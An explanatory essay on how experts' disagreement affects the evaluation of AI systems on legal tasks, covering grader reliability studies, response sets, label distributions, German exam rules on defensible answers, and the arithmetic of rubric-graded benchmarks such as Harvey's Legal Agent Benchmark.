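Agreement also depends on what the experts have to decide. Nagl's survey lists a weighted kappa of 0.49 among three experts who graded AI answers to Swiss law exams, and a kappa of 0.64 between attorneys who checked answers to American legal research questions against yes-or-no criteria. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but lawyers plausibly agree more readily on whether a memo mentions the fraud exception than on how many points it deserves.

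### Where the grading rule was silent

Average agreement can hide a few items on which experts hold opposite views. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded the same 15 essays, five answers to each of three questions. The examiners had written the questions and model answers. They all applied the Bar Council's official regulation, which awards up to 10 points, and did not see one another's scores.

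Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 overall. In the published scores, the squared difference between two examiners' scores for the same essay averaged 5.97, and the squared difference between any two scores in the table averaged 9.31, so alpha is 1 − 5.97 / 9.31. Alpha was 0.75 on two of the questions and −0.34 on the third.

Most of the disagreement came from three essays on the third question. Each correctly concluded that a company was bound by its director's act, but omitted the section of the code that protects third parties acting in good faith. Under the regulation, a correct answer gets 0 or 1 point if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good. The regulation doesn't specify a score for a correct answer that omits the decisive section.

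| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contested essay | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second contested essay | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third contested essay | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average of the other 12 essays | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The examiners agreed that the result was right, and disagreed about how much the omission mattered. Without these three essays, alpha rises to 0.73. The sample is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from −0.09 to 0.71, so 0.36 says little about how Thai examiners agree in general. The split itself is harder to dismiss as chance, because examiner A took the same strict view three times. (The LLM judges in the study mostly sided with the majority.)

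An evaluator who had hired only one examiner would have recorded these answers as good if that examiner was B and as failures if it was A, and nothing in the data would have indicated a dispute.

### Generalizability theory

A single agreement figure mixes several kinds of disagreement. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for tests with human graders, separates them. Suppose one AI system writes memos on many tasks, and several lawyers grade every memo, some of them more than once. A simple model of one grade is

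grade = overall average + task + grader + occasion + task-by-grader + remainder

The task part of a score is high if every lawyer thought the system did well on that task. The grader part is how severely a lawyer grades in general. The occasion part covers changes over time, such as stricter grading at the end of a long day. The task-by-grader part is a lawyer's reaction to one memo beyond what that lawyer's severity and the memo's general quality would predict. After estimating the variance of each part, an evaluator can calculate how reliable a test would be with more tasks, graders or occasions.

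Severity is relatively easy to handle. If a lawyer grades everything two points too low, an evaluator can add two points, or have the same lawyer grade every system so the effect cancels out. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory, therefore distinguishes error that changes the order of the answers from error that shifts all scores up or down.

No such correction works for the task-by-grader part, which dominates in contested cases. Examiner A in the Thai study was only slightly stricter than the others on the 12 ordinary essays. Adding 0.7 points to A's scores would remove that difference but still leave A almost five points below the others on the contested essays. The effect was milder in the German scripts, where about three quarters of the variance between graders remained after allowing for severity in the first two groups, and about half in the third.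 One grader gave the lowest grade to two scripts and the highest to another.

Some of that remainder is noise, since Hufeld's graders saw each script only once. To separate a settled opinion from a slip, the same person has to grade the same answer again. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that estimates how consistently people repeat their own labels and uses the result to separate stable opinions from noise. More grades will average out the noise, but if stable opinions differ, someone must decide whose opinion counts. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, found that random variation and readers' personal preferences together made up more than half of the variability in grades for student writing.

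More tasks reduce the effect of task-by-grader disagreements on a system's average score, provided that the disagreements are unrelated from one task to the next. They do nothing for a client who needs to know whether one particular memo is good. They also don't help if a grader consistently favours one system. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out this case. With one grader, however many tasks there are, reliability cannot exceed

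system variance / (system variance + system-by-grader variance)

Anand derived the limit for benchmarks with LLM judges, but the same algebra applies to human graders. Suppose the only grader is a law firm partner who likes short memos, and one of the systems writes tersely. If the system variance is 4 and the system-by-grader variance is 2, the limit is 0.67. A thousand more tasks would only give a more precise estimate of what this partner likes. Two more partners with independent tastes would raise the limit to 4 / (4 + 2/3), or 0.86.

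### Does disagreement limit an AI system's score?

An AI system can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another, though many researchers have assumed it can't. If 60% of lawyers think a clause requires consent and 40% think it doesn't, two lawyers picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A system that always answers "consent needed" agrees with a random lawyer 60% of the time, and almost always with the majority of a large panel.

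Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated annotators to test the assumption that a model can't agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two annotators applied the same underlying rule, but with a lot of random error. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at only 0.16, because the model had learned the rule without copying the errors. The model often had the higher agreement even when the annotators had different thresholds for the same label. It had the lower agreement when it lacked information that strongly influenced the annotators, which is a realistic problem in legal work if the lawyers know the client and the system doesn't.

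Disagreement among experts limits how closely a system can agree with one of them, but that limit is higher than the agreement between two experts. On the usual assumptions, a system's correlation with a grader cannot exceed the square root of the grader's reliability. For one of the 1968 professors, the limit is the square root of 0.58, or 0.76. A system could exceed this only by learning that professor's quirks. For the average of the whole panel, the limit is 0.98, so the professors' disagreement would explain almost none of a poor result.

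A system that scores above the level of human agreement is therefore not necessarily better than the experts, and one that reaches that level may still have room to improve. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy, but that result concerns questions with a true answer. When a panel splits 60 to 40 on a contested case, a test that scores only against the majority rewards a system for siding with the 60% and cannot show whether it would recognise the other 40% as defensible.

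### Should graders discuss their grades?

Examination boards don't usually accept this much disagreement. Nagl describes the common remedies. Graders practise on the same scripts, organisers plant scripts with known scores to catch graders whose standards drift, and two people grade independently before a third resolves large differences. Bavaria's examination office averages the two grades if they are up to two points apart and brings in a third grader if the gap is three or more. If graders in the state examination varied as much as Hufeld's did, about one in three scripts would need a third grader.

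Graders have good reason to discuss their disagreements. They overlook passages that a colleague can point out, and they read the same criteria differently. Nagl cites research in which shared criteria failed to make law marking consistent when graders had no process for comparing their standards. If mistakes remain in a benchmark's answer key, systems will lose marks for correct answers.

But people also change their grades for bad reasons. Graders move towards a grade they have already seen, and a junior associate may give way to a partner. Arbitration can also produce agreement that the graders may never have reached, as in the study of EU legislation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues held no practice round for their examiners, because it would have erased the differences in interpretation they wanted to study.

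Which argument is stronger depends on why the graders disagree. The Thai examiners could have met and agreed that an answer without the decisive section deserves at most 2 points, or at least 6. Either rule would have made the exam fairer by holding every candidate to the same standard. But no examiner had overlooked anything, so their agreement would have set a convention without showing which view was correct. An AI system that had followed the rejected view would then lose points under a rule made after it wrote its answer.

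An evaluator can get most of the benefit of discussion and still preserve disagreement. The graders first record their grades independently. They then exchange reasons, and change a grade only if someone identifies a fact, clause or authority that they missed. Where they still differ, both grades stay in the data. This takes more of the lawyers' time and relies on them to be honest about why they changed their minds, but readers can see how much the graders agreed independently and how much they agreed after correcting oversights.

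### Split votes as labels

Courts routinely record how their judges voted, and many publish the counts. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collects the votes in about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Most benchmarks built on that court's decisions record only the outcome, so a 4–3 vote and a 7–0 vote get the same label. With the votes, an evaluator can also test whether a model is less confident about the cases that divided the judges. The confidence of the models in the study matched the judges' votes poorly.

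Judges split on only about 7% of 17,604 votes, each on one alleged violation in one case, and a single judge dissented in about 60% of the split seven-judge votes. Even if every split had been 4–3, two judges on the same bench would have agreed on roughly 96% of votes. This high agreement doesn't show that judges are far more reliable than exam graders, because judges choose between two outcomes instead of 19 grades, many of their cases fall under settled law, and they vote after discussing the case with one another.

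The reasons for the splits are also different. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the social and political context of the cases, and careless errors probably explain few of the splits. The judges come from countries with different legal traditions, and the Convention they apply uses deliberately flexible language. A judge's dissent is good evidence that a competent lawyer could defend the losing answer. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence that no competent lawyer could defend a different answer, because the judges may have had doubts they did not think worth a dissent, or reached the same result for incompatible reasons.

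## Scoring when more than one answer is defensible

A benchmark that records only a court's decision gives no credit to a system that sides with the dissent, even if the vote was 4–3. An evaluator can avoid this by changing what the experts record or how those records affect the score. German courts have faced the same problem in law examinations, and their rules are more detailed than any in AI evaluation.

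### Marking every reasonable answer

Most tests use forced choice, in which a grader has to pick one label even if two seem acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for items on which a single grader finds more than one rating reasonable. It proposes replacing forced choice with response sets, in which graders mark every rating that could reasonably apply.

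In their notation, O is the set of options, S is the subset that one grader finds reasonable, and Q is the collection of all subsets a grader could give. For a yes-or-no question, O is {Yes, No} and Q has three members: {Yes}, {No} and {Yes, No}.

Suppose a supply contract forbids transfer "by operation of law" without the supplier's consent, and two lawyers are asked whether a planned merger needs that consent. Both think either answer is defensible, so each gives the response set {Yes, No}. When they have to choose one, the first says Yes because an unnecessary request does little harm, and the second says No because the client is in a hurry to close. A forced-choice test would record a disagreement even though the two lawyers have the same view of the law.

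A matrix called F gives the probability that a grader with a particular response set picks each option under forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues illustrate it with an item on which 30% of graders accept both answers and are equally likely to pick either. Each group below has 100 lawyers. In the second group, 30 lawyers accept both answers, as in that example. The other two groups differ from it only in how many lawyers hold each view.

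| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Accept only No | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Accept both | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Forced choice, Yes to No | 35 to 65 | 35 to 65 | 35 to 65 |
| Accept Yes at all | 35 | 50 | 65 |

Forced choice gives the same result for all three groups. But if a benchmark credits any answer that at least 40% of lawyers accept, a system that answers Yes is wrong by the first group's standard and right by the other two. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions say what to pick when several options seem reasonable. A "Maybe" option reserved for those cases would be enough.

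*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* also tests how forced-choice labels affect the selection of an LLM judge. Across 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether a summary is fluent or a comment is toxic, it measures how well each judge matched human decisions that took response sets into account. By this measure, Mistral Small was the best of eight models on the toxicity task, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse. Forced choice had ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. The paper's conference abstract, which covers nine models, reports that judges selected on forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse.

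That figure is a worst case. On one task, about whether one sentence follows from another, a forced-choice measure still picked the best judge. More importantly, the human response sets were simulated, because the available human data contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a probability that a grader who had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for a range of values. Until that probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. None of the tasks was legal, and how often lawyers find both answers reasonable is unknown. A small study could investigate this, since 100 items rated both ways were enough in these experiments to correct most of the error.

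Response sets need a fixed list of options. A memo doesn't have one, but its possible grades do form such a list, so an examiner can mark every grade that seems reasonable. In the Thai study, examiner A gave 1 point to an essay that the others gave 7 and 8. If A had marked only 1 as reasonable, the examiners would really disagree, but if A had marked everything from 1 to 7, that range would have included the score one of the others gave. Nagl recommends that researchers who test automatic graders accept a set of grades wherever several are defensible.

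A grader may mark every answer as reasonable, out of politeness or fatigue, so that every system passes. An evaluator can check for this by including a few answers that are plainly wrong. Response sets also take more thought than single labels, so they cost more in lawyers' fees.

### Scoring against the spread of opinion

An evaluator can also keep the share of experts who chose each answer, called a label distribution, and score a system by how closely its own probabilities match. A system's probabilities can come from asking it the same question many times. One common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

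divergence = sum over answers of h × ln(h / s)

Here h is the share of experts who chose an answer and s is the share the system gives it. The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the two move apart. Take again the clause on which lawyers split 60 to 40 in favour of "consent needed":

| System | Share for "consent needed" | Matches the majority? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 65% | Yes | 0.005 |
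| Y | 95% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Z | 45% | No | 0.05 |

Scoring by majority label gives X and Y full credit and Z none. The divergence puts Z far ahead of Y, because Y treats a disputed clause as almost settled. A buyer's lawyer who relied on Y would get little warning that the other side has an argument. (If a system gives no probability at all to an answer that some lawyer chose, the divergence is infinite, so evaluators who sample a system only ten times need to adjust for zeros.)

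The method needs more experts than most legal benchmarks have. Three lawyers picked at random would all agree on this clause 28% of the time, and 35% of the time most of them would say "no consent needed". With three lawyers, the estimated share holding each view has a standard error of 28 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 takes 24 lawyers. If only one lawyer in five holds the minority view, a panel of three will include no one who holds it about half the time. Guerdan and colleagues themselves accepted data with as few as three ratings per item.

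More clauses can partly make up for small panels. With three lawyers per clause, even a system that always answers 60% would have an average divergence of 0.21, but chance adds the same amount, on average, to every system's divergence. Thirty clauses like this one would be enough to show that system Y performs poorly, but not to separate X reliably from Z.

A larger panel doesn't solve every problem. If the 40% who answered "no consent needed" had overlooked a definition, a system would score better on the divergence by making the same mistake 40% of the time. The lawyers should therefore correct oversights before anyone calculates the shares. And if they were forced to choose one answer, a 60 to 40 split could mean that they firmly disagree or that they all accept both answers. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the divergence mainly for data sets that contain only forced choices.

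### A leaderboard for each attorney

Pooling opinions can also hide differences that a client cares about. Suppose two partners each compare 100 pairs of memos, with one memo in each pair from a terse system and the other from a thorough system. One prefers the terse memo 80 times, and the other prefers the thorough memo 80 times. The pooled result is 100 wins for each system, which looks like a tie even though each partner has a clear favourite.

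LegalBench2, the successor to LegalBench, is meant to score legal work that has more than one defensible answer. In *LegalBench2*, a talk abstract from September 2026, Guha describes the quality of much legal work as contested and a matter of degree. The benchmark covers fields including transactional work, litigation, legal education, civil legal aid and arbitration, and ranks responses by the pairwise preferences of multiple attorneys. Guha lists leaderboards for individual attorneys among the research problems the benchmark opens up.

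The public descriptions contain no results. In April 2026 the project's web page, LegalBench V2, still had a call for lawyers to contribute tasks and data, and it offered no data set or leaderboard. The September abstract describes the benchmark as already built, but doesn't give the number of attorneys, agreement figures or a ranking of systems. As of that month, the per-attorney leaderboard was a proposal with no published evidence that it works.

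The page's worked example also doesn't test a case where experts disagree. It compares two summaries of a court ruling for a litigator who wants plain English. One puts the holding after two paragraphs of procedural history and uses unexplained Latin, while the other starts with the holding. Few litigators would disagree about which is better. Another task the page suggests would be a better test. The task is to draft a clause that sets where a Delaware technology company and a Californian vendor must sue each other, in the company's favour. Two good lawyers could disagree about how strongly the clause should favour the company.

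Individual leaderboards would need many judgments from each attorney. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and 20 comparisons for each pair would take 900 judgments. A Bradley-Terry model, which estimates one strength for each system from all its comparisons, could work with fewer. An LLM judge that had learned one attorney's preferences could supply the rest, provided someone checked it against new judgments by the same attorney. But an attorney's preference may not be defensible. If a partner likes confident memos and doesn't notice that one cites an overruled case, the system that wrote it still gets credit on that partner's leaderboard.

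### The German rule on defensible answers

When a question in Germany's state law examinations has no clearly determinable answer, the examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. The examiner has a margin of judgment, but the candidate has latitude in answering (*Antwortspielraum*). The Federal Constitutional Court set out this rule in 1991, and VG München's *Neubewertung schriftlicher Arbeiten der Ersten Juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2021), a judgment of Munich's administrative court, restates it. The constitutional freedom of occupation limits how examiners can grade because the examinations control entry to the legal profession.

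Another rule is that an examiner who penalises a mistake may not also penalise follow-on errors, which are steps that follow logically from the mistake and are wrong only because of it. VG Würzburg's *Neubewertung einer Klausur in der Ersten Juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2021) applied this rule to a candidate who had failed the examination with a written average of 3.75 points when she needed 3.8.

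The disputed question concerned an unmarried couple, one of whom had paid €175,000 towards a house on the other's land and wanted the money back after they separated. The candidate wrongly assumed that the rules for winding up a civil-law partnership apply to every unmarried couple who separate. She then asked whether a rule for divorcing spouses could apply by analogy. An analogy requires a gap in the law, and she found none because she thought the partnership rules already covered the couple. The second examiner criticised both steps, but the court held that they rested on a single misunderstanding, which the examiner could count against her only once.

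The first examiner had given the answer 3 points and the second 2. The court concluded that the double counting explained the difference. It ordered a new second examiner to regrade the answer, because the original one had defended the grade too firmly to be impartial. One extra point from the new examiner would raise the candidate's average to 3.83, just above the required level.

Rubrics for AI systems can penalize one error several times. Suppose a system misreads the $5 million cap in the buyer's contract as $500,000, underestimates what the buyer can recover, and so advises against suing. A rubric that gives one point each for the cap, the recovery and the advice takes off three points for this one misreading, as many as for three unrelated mistakes. If the test is meant to measure legal skill, deducting only once, as the German rule does, gives a more accurate score. That score is less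 useful to a client, because the advice is wrong however the error arose. An evaluator should therefore decide beforehand whether to measure the system's skill or the usefulness of its memo.

### Do these rules let weak answers through?

As Nagl explains, the German rule protects an answer's conclusion but not its mark. An examiner who accepts the conclusion can still give few points for thin reasoning. A benchmark with such a rule could therefore still distinguish good work from bad, even if almost any answer is defensible to somebody.

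The Würzburg candidate lost on this point in another part of her answer, where she treated the €175,000 as a gift. The prevailing view is that such payments between partners are usually not gifts, but some scholars disagree. The court accepted that a candidate could defensibly side with those scholars, but she never mentioned the debate, so the examiners were entitled to deduct points for missing the central problem.

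A rubric can work the same way if its criteria don't depend on the conclusion. For the buyer's memo, the criterion "concludes that the buyer can recover $5 million" penalises a careful lawyer who thinks the contract covers only lost earnings. The criterion "explains whether the contract allows the buyer to multiply its lost earnings, and deals with the main argument against its view" gives credit for either conclusion, but only if the memo explains the reasoning. A bare statement that both views are possible fails this second criterion.

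### Points for a step that never arises

Even a rubric that credits either conclusion can be unfair if one conclusion leads to more work than the other. In Nagl's example, step A of a question carries four points and step B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. In the buyer's memo, A could be whether a buyer who knew the seller's statement was false can still claim under the indemnity, and B could be how large the loss is. If the buyer can't claim, there is no reason to calculate the loss.

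Suppose two candidates argue A equally well, and each earns three of the four points for it. One answers no, which is defensible, and stops. The other answers yes, continues to B and earns four of the six points for B.

| | Points earned | Score out of 10 | Score out of the points available on that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers no, so B never arises | 3 | 30% | 75% |
| Answers yes and continues to B | 7 | 70% | 70% |

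If the answer is marked out of ten, the first candidate can't score above 40%, however good the argument, and loses marks for a conclusion that the examiner has to accept. If it is marked out of four, a perfect answer to A alone gets full marks for less than half the work, and the first candidate beats someone who argued A just as well and then made a reasonable estimate of the loss.

Recalculating the scores afterwards can't fix this, because the rubric doesn't measure what the first candidate could have done with B. Nagl's solution is for the examiner to plan separate paths in advance and weight them so that equally good work earns equal points, even if one path is shorter. On the path where the buyer can't claim under the indemnity, for example, six points could go to analysing whether it can claim for fraud instead. Or the task can ask for an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*), in which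 the candidate continues as if the answer to A had been yes. A benchmark can do this with one sentence in the instructions, such as "Estimate the loss even if you conclude that the buyer has no claim."

The grader also has to record why a step is missing. If a memo doesn't mention the loss, the candidate may have forgotten it or validly concluded that it doesn't matter. If the answer to A was indefensible, the grader should judge what follows as if that answer were right, but still count any new mistake in B. When an answer contradicts itself, the grader shouldn't simply choose whichever path scores better. A person should read any answer that takes a path nobody planned for.

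An LLM judge may not be able to follow these instructions. Nagl's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on alternative paths or follow-on errors. LLM judges also tend to agree with the majority of human graders, so they may score minority views unfairly.

### Who decides what is defensible

Someone has to decide which answers count as defensible under each of these methods. With response sets or label distributions, the evaluator decides by choosing the lawyers and, if the benchmark uses a cut-off, the share of them who must accept an answer. Raising the cut-off in the merger example from 40% to 60% would make Yes wrong by the second group's standard. With an individual leaderboard, one attorney decides.

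In Germany, the administrative courts decide whether an answer is defensible if a candidate sues. The candidate has to identify the grading error and cite published support for the disputed view. A court can consult experts, but VG München notes that judges normally know enough law to decide the question themselves. The courts leave the number of points, the weight of a defect and the quality of the presentation to the examiners. The candidate in the Munich case, who had also scored 3.75 and had no attempts left, argued among other things that his order of analysis was better than the model solution's. The court treated the order as a matter for the examiners and dismissed the claim.

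A benchmark could set up a similar appeals process. Developers or outside lawyers would contest a score by citing authority, an independent lawyer would rule on the objection, and the evaluator would regrade every system on any criterion that changed. But people can only contest criteria they have seen, and published criteria can't be used in a held-out test set. The evaluator could instead show the criteria to a few lawyers who have no stake in the result, or retire each group of tasks after opening it to appeals.

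An appeal would be most useful when a system makes a sound argument that nobody on the panel had thought of. Response sets collected beforehand can't include it, and a rubric may have no criterion for it, so a lawyer has to read the argument and decide whether the reasons are good enough.

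## Benchmarks graded by rubric

Few evaluators can pay lawyers to read thousands of memos. Nagl finds that since 2025 the leading legal benchmarks have settled on a cheaper design, in which an LLM judge checks each answer against a rubric that an expert wrote for the task. A large example is Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in May 2026, which tests agents, or language models that can open files, run programs and write documents over many steps. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes about 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas with more than 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task.

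### One task from start to finish

LAB's tasks come from real client matters, split into jobs that a partner would hand to an associate. Each task consists of an instruction (50 words on average), a folder of documents, and a piece of work that the agent must produce.

In one task, a fictional buyer is acquiring all of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent receives background on the deal and a data room, the company documents that a seller opens to the buyer's lawyers. This one holds eight important contracts, along with papers that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, and the agent has to work out which files are relevant. The partner asks the agent to find the change-of-control provisions, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

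These documents contain nine legal issues planted for the task. One is that a licence involving a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive if Crestview gets a new owner. Each issue has four to nine criteria covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action, for a total of 57. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the memo reports the change to the Pinnacle licence. Others require adding up the total financial exposure, putting all the consents and waivers on one timeline, or reconciling the contracts' conflicting definitions of a change of control.

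An LLM judge then marks each criterion as pass or fail. Evaluators summarise these verdicts in two ways. The criterion pass rate is the average share of criteria that an answer meets, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which an answer meets every criterion. A Crestview memo that meets 56 of the 57 criteria scores 98% on the first measure but counts as a fail on the second. Harvey uses the all-pass rate as LAB's main score.

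### Points, deductions and whole documents

Harvey's earlier benchmark, BigLaw Bench, gives partial credit. According to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), its tasks come from time entries, the records of work that lawyers bill to clients. Each requirement in a rubric carries points according to its importance. Faults carry negative points, including the wrong tone or length, irrelevant material, and hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. The score is

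answer score = (points earned − points deducted) / positive points available

On a 20-point rubric, a memo that earns 17 points and loses 4 for an invented clause scores 65%, the same as a memo that earns 13 and contains no faults. A partner would treat them very differently, because the first contains a false statement that someone has to find, while the second only needs additions. Harvey calculates a separate source score, the share of correct statements that the answer supports by citing the right document. A memo can state a $10 million termination fee correctly and still lose the source point if it doesn't cite the contract.

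Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and sells an AI system called CoCounsel Legal, relies more on lawyers' overall judgment. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes the company's benchmark, CoCoBench, as hundreds of tasks written by attorneys, each with a reference answer that attorneys drafted and reviewed. Automatic checks run on every output. Attorneys also read the whole work product and assess its correctness, completeness, readability and fitness for professional use. In one task, a client has received an antitrust complaint and wants to know its defences. The complaint is the only document supplied, so the agent has to research the law itself.

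Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, objects that criteria that only test whether something is present can give the same score to a memo that merely states a legal standard and one that applies it to the facts and deals with competing interpretations. A careful author can write criteria that require the application too, but it is harder to write a yes-or-no criterion for how persuasive the application is, which an experienced reader can judge directly.

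In the same article, Alexander reports that attorneys judged CoCounsel's work stronger than the reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. Thomson Reuters was testing its own product, and Alexander doesn't say how many attorneys compared each pair or whether they knew which answer came from the system. If the figure is right, a score based on closeness to the reference would have penalised CoCounsel for doing better on about 20 tasks. Whole-document review avoids that problem, but its results depend on who reads the document. The reliability of a single grader of law exams was only about 0.6.

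### Choices in writing a rubric

A criterion can give credit for a result or for the argument behind it. Some results have a clear answer. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) quotes a LAB criterion that requires an executive summary to include a total contract value of $43.2 million. When the result is disputable, as a severity rating is, the criterion can credit the argument instead, as in the rubric for the buyer's memo. That also makes it harder to earn credit by guessing, since a random choice among three ratings is right a third of the time.

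Yes-or-no criteria are easier to agree on than grades. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers independently judged 2,464 binary criteria on AI work for 24 banking tasks, such as valuation models. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. Part of this agreement comes from the format because, as Nagl points out, coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. The rubric's author had also already decided many questions on which the bankers might have disagreed, such as whether an analysis needs a particular table.

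An answer can fail a binary criterion over a small difference. In an example from Thomson Reuters (2024), the ideal answer to a question about assigning a contract was "Yes, with 30 days' prior written notice". The model's short answer was "Yes, with notice", although it mentioned the 30 days elsewhere. The automatic grader treated the difference as minor and accepted the answer. The same answer would have failed a binary criterion that required the notice period in the short answer. Nagl also recommends separate labels for "uncertain" and "check failed", so that a file the grader could not open doesn't count as a legal mistake.

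Partial credit requires weighting the criteria. If a rubric sets no weights, each issue counts in proportion to its number of criteria. An issue split into nine criteria then counts more than twice as much as one split into four, even if the second could stop the sale. The Chinese benchmark *LexRubric* (2026) limits this effect by forbidding multiple criteria in one rubric from testing the same legal point. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gives each criterion a weight from one to three and requires at least one criterion of weight three to cover the central legal conclusion. Averaging across tasks can also introduce weights. *RRSI* (2026), a study of software for running agents, scores LAB by pooling the criteria from all tasks, so a task with 100 criteria counts five times as much as one with 20.

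Deductions raise the question of how many points to take off for one serious error. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge used an examination committee's criteria and solution to grade three judgments written by a model. The LLM judge gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. German writers on law examinations want graders to define in advance which errors should fail an answer on their own, although examiners disagree about which errors those are. The Polish study did not test whether such a rule would have corrected the LLM judge's scores.

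### Who writes the criteria

Nagl recommends that an expert finalize the rubric before grading starts, and that the evaluator apply any later correction to every answer. Rubrics do contain defects; Vals AI reports, for example, that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from LAB's 120 held-out tasks. Under the all-pass rule, one unsolvable criterion makes a task impossible to pass, so these 17 could have affected up to 14% of the tasks.

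Rubrics take experts a long time to write. According to Nagl, each item in PLawBench took about three hours of expert time, including its rubric. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the criteria instead, developing their method on 16 LAB tasks and testing it on another four. Using only the instruction and the documents, the model generated a large pool of possible criteria, which covered 87.6% of those in rubrics written by senior lawyers. The top 60 criteria in an automatic ranking of the pool covered only 34.9%. The top 60 in a ranking based on the lawyers' rubrics covered the full 87.6%, so the pool contained the right criteria but the automatic ranking failed to pick them out.

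The experiment is small, and the model that generated the criteria also decided whether they matched the lawyers' criteria. A second senior lawyer would not have picked the same 60 criteria as the first, so some of the gap may reflect ordinary differences of opinion. Even so, the result suggests that the scarce skill in writing a rubric is deciding what matters. For LAB, those decisions were organised by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. LawSites, a legal technology news site, notes that Harvey's team and its research partners chose what counts as good legal work, but doesn't consider the benchmark unreliable for that reason.

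### The arithmetic of all-pass scoring

An all-pass score is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose a memo meets all 60 criteria in a rubric, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each one. If these mistakes are independent, the memo passes with probability 0.99^60, or about 55%. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates and for rubrics of 20 and 100 criteria, the ends of the range that *RRSI* reports for LAB.

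| Met criteria wrongly failed | 20 criteria | 60 criteria | 100 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 13% |

Overlooking a real failure affects the all-pass rate less than wrongly failing a met criterion. A memo with one real failure passes only if the judge overlooks that failure and makes no mistake on the other 59 criteria. If the judge overlooks 10% of real failures and wrongly fails 1% of met criteria, such a memo passes 5.5% of the time. The judge's mistakes therefore lower the all-pass rate unless memos with one failure outnumber perfect ones by more than eight to one.

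Human graders would have trouble with this rule too. The figures from Dücker and colleagues imply that each banker failed about 6% of the criteria that the other passed. Their rubrics had a median of 104 criteria, so if disagreements were independent, one banker would confirm the other's perfect score about once in 600 tries. The true rate of confirmation is probably higher, because the AI work in the study met only about two thirds of the criteria, and better work should cause fewer disputes.

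In practice, a judge's mistakes may not be independent. Vals AI found that LAB's grading software had dropped tracked changes from Word files, so judges could not see which words an agent had inserted or deleted. This one bug could affect every criterion about a marked-up contract. Vals AI has fixed it. Harvey's final score is now the average of two judges' all-pass rates.

The agents' own failures also cluster in certain tasks. Gemini 4 Argon passed every criterion on 27.1% of the tasks in Vals AI's ranking and had a criterion pass rate of 96.3%. If its failures were independent and each task had 60 criteria, it would have fully passed about 10% of tasks. Differences in rubric length explain some of the gap, since short rubrics are easier to pass in full. But even if lengths were spread evenly from 20 to 100 criteria, independent failures would give only about 15%.

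Failures cluster partly because several criteria depend on finding the same issue. An agent that overlooks the Pinnacle clause will probably also miss its severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. If an agent handled each of the nine Crestview issues either entirely right or entirely wrong, and got 96.3% of issues right, it would pass the whole task 71% of the time. The observed pass rate of 27.1% lies between that figure and the rate expected if criteria failed independently. With 60 criteria per task, the observed rate implies that Gemini 4 Argon missed an average of about three criteria in the tasks it failed.

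Because of clustering, the criterion pass rate is a poor guide to the all-pass rate. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) tested ten set-ups on all 1,251 public LAB tasks. Some set-ups added Parthenon, a collection of work plans and checking tools, to a model's harness (the software, tools and instructions it runs within). The table shows results for two models with and without Parthenon.

| Set-up | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
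|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with Parthenon | 89.9% | 11.0% |
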